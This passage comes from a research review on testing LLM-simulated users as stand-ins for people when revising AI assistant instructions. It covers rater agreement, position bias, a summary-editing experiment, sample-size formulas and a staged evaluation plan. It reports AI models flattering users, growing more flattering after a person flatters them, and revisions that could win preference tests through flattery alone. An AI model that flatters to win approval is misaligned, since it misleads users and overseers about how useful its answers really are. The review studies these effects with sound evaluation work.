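| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | about 56% |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | about 79% |

The averages can agree even when individual choices don't, because errors in opposite directions cancel out over 1,855 sets of rankings, leaving the preferences that most people share. Both people and simulated users tended to prefer longer, more specific and more flattering answers, and this may be enough to rank four assistants correctly. Simulated users like these could help a developer choose general instructions for a large group, but they are a weak basis for deciding what the email user wants.

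Simulated users that held their own conversations also favoured the assistant listed first, ranking it best 44.9 per cent of the time and the last of the four 7.2 per cent. People ranked each position best between 23.2 and 28.6 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so this bias largely averaged out. If a program always showed the answer from the old instructions first, the simulated users' bias would make almost any revision look bad.

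The model tended to become slightly more flattering in its next message after a person flattered it, but slightly less flattering after a simulated user did. A developer using simulated users to check whether new instructions encourage flattery could therefore miss mutual flattery that escalates only with people.

### When people tested written notes

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) came closer to testing the loop itself. It used a simplified version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which an assistant learns from a user's edits. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and the user edited each summary for an audience, such as young children or busy managers. One version of the assistant did not learn from the edits, another received the last five edits as examples, and another kept a written list of the user's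 preferences, which it updated after every edit.

After a single edit by GPT-4o, acting as the user, both learning methods beat the version that learned nothing, but they then stopped improving. Gröner and Chiou repeated the experiment with people, using ten articles instead of 20. Summaries improved significantly between the first article and the last only when the assistant used written preferences (p = 0.003), not examples. The researchers don't trust this improvement because only eight people were in that group, and all of them seemed to have just cut sentences, with little rewording. They conclude that learning provided no benefit, although the simulation had suggested it would.

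The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The analysis included only 30 of the 76 recruits. The others didn't finish, finished in under five minutes or left the first summary unchanged. The written-preferences group lost the most people, possibly because its pages took longer to load. With 13 people in the examples group, a one-sided test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The simulated gains were hard to reproduce, but the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

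The details are more convincing than the significance tests. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's edited summaries averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. GPT-4o rewrote the text in a consistent, exaggerated style that made its preferences easy to infer, while people mostly deleted text. In one case, the reviser correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries were no shorter. The note gave no target length, so the assistant couldn't tell how long the next summary should be. A reviser that learned from the email user's edits could easily make the same mistake.

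In this experiment, the notes for people came from people's own edits. It therefore tests whether a method that works in simulation also works with people, but not whether people benefit from notes that a simulated user helped write. The small check by Gao and colleagues did test that, although the researchers told the judges which preferences to apply. The check recorded 11 wins in 15 pairs, and a result at least as lopsided would occur about 12 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good.

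Developers of medical AI have combined simulated and human tests on a larger scale. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes using simulated patients and an automatic rater to guide the prompts and design of AMIE, a system that conducts medical consultations. For an earlier version, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) used simulated dialogues with automated feedback, then compared the system with primary care doctors in 149 scenarios played by patient actors. A comparison with doctors can show how good the finished system is, but measuring how much the simulated feedback contributed would also require patients to consult a version developed without it.

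In these studies, no one used their own preferences to compare instructions revised entirely with simulated users against the originals. The evidence that such revisions help real users therefore comes from related experiments.

### How many comparisons a human test needs

Suppose people see an answer written under the old instructions and one written under the new, and choose between them. If the instructions are equally good, the new ones win half the time. Let p be their true win rate. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent comparisons is approximately

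n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)² = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 in the first expression comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely outcomes.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | about 3,100 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 58% | about 310 |
| 65% | about 90 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. A developer who hopes for a result like the 58 per cent in Suh and colleagues' study should plan for more than 310 comparisons, because the true advantage may well be smaller.

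Several choices by one person aren't independent, so more choices are needed in total. If each person makes m choices, and any two of those choices have a correlation of ρ, the total number has to increase by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five choices each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Detecting a win rate of 55 per cent would then take about 1,400 choices from 281 people. At the $10 per participant that Suh and colleagues paid, this would cost $2,810, which is affordable for a company but too much to spend on every revision.

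To test personal notes, each participant should compare answers based on their own notes with answers written without them. Averaging over participants shows whether the method works in general. Whether it works for one person can also be tested when that person's preference is strong. By the same formula, about 22 comparisons are enough if the email user would choose the personalised email 80 per cent of the time, but she would have to judge 780 pairs of emails if she would choose it 55 per cent of the time.

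### A test in three stages

Human comparisons are expensive, so it makes sense to discard bad revisions with cheaper tests first. The developer should stop revising the instructions before the tests begin, so that the results can't influence them.

1. **Unseen simulators.** Both sets of instructions face simulated users that had no part in the revisions, including at least one fine-tuned on real messages. New judges score the conversations. The developer should also vary the simulators' prompts, since a brief instruction to be less polite changed the difficulty level of most of Seshadri and colleagues' tasks. A revision that helps only with its original partner fails here.
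2. **Recorded human conversations.** The assistant answers real messages from people under both sets of instructions, as in WildBench. This tests one answer at a time, because the person's recorded reply may not fit the new answer.
3. **People.** Participants use both versions for tasks of their own, without knowing which is which, for long enough to see how the assistant handles a complaint.

Recordings can also show whether a simulator is good enough for the first stage. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of five people, on about 1,000 messages each. The researchers then replayed sessions left out of training, had the simulator write the next message, and asked a judge to tell that message from the real one. Few developers will have 1,000 messages from the email user, but even 20 of her past replies could show whether her simulator complains about the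 same things she does.

The first two stages are better at ruling out revisions than at confirming them, because a revision that passes both may still not help people. The assistant trained with basic role-play would have passed both: it gained 11.9 points with an unseen simulator and had a 55.4 per cent win rate on WildBench.

The human test should include a third set of instructions, which a model has revised without seeing any simulated conversations. Melcer and colleagues found that this kind of revision alone raised accuracy on two of their three datasets. If people like these instructions as much as the ones revised using simulated conversations, the simulated user has contributed nothing. It would also help to record what people do with the answers, such as how much of an email they change before sending it. In *PRISM-X*, people gave higher ratings to more flattering answers, so a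 revision could win the comparison by making the assistant more flattering, even if people still had to rewrite just as much of each email.
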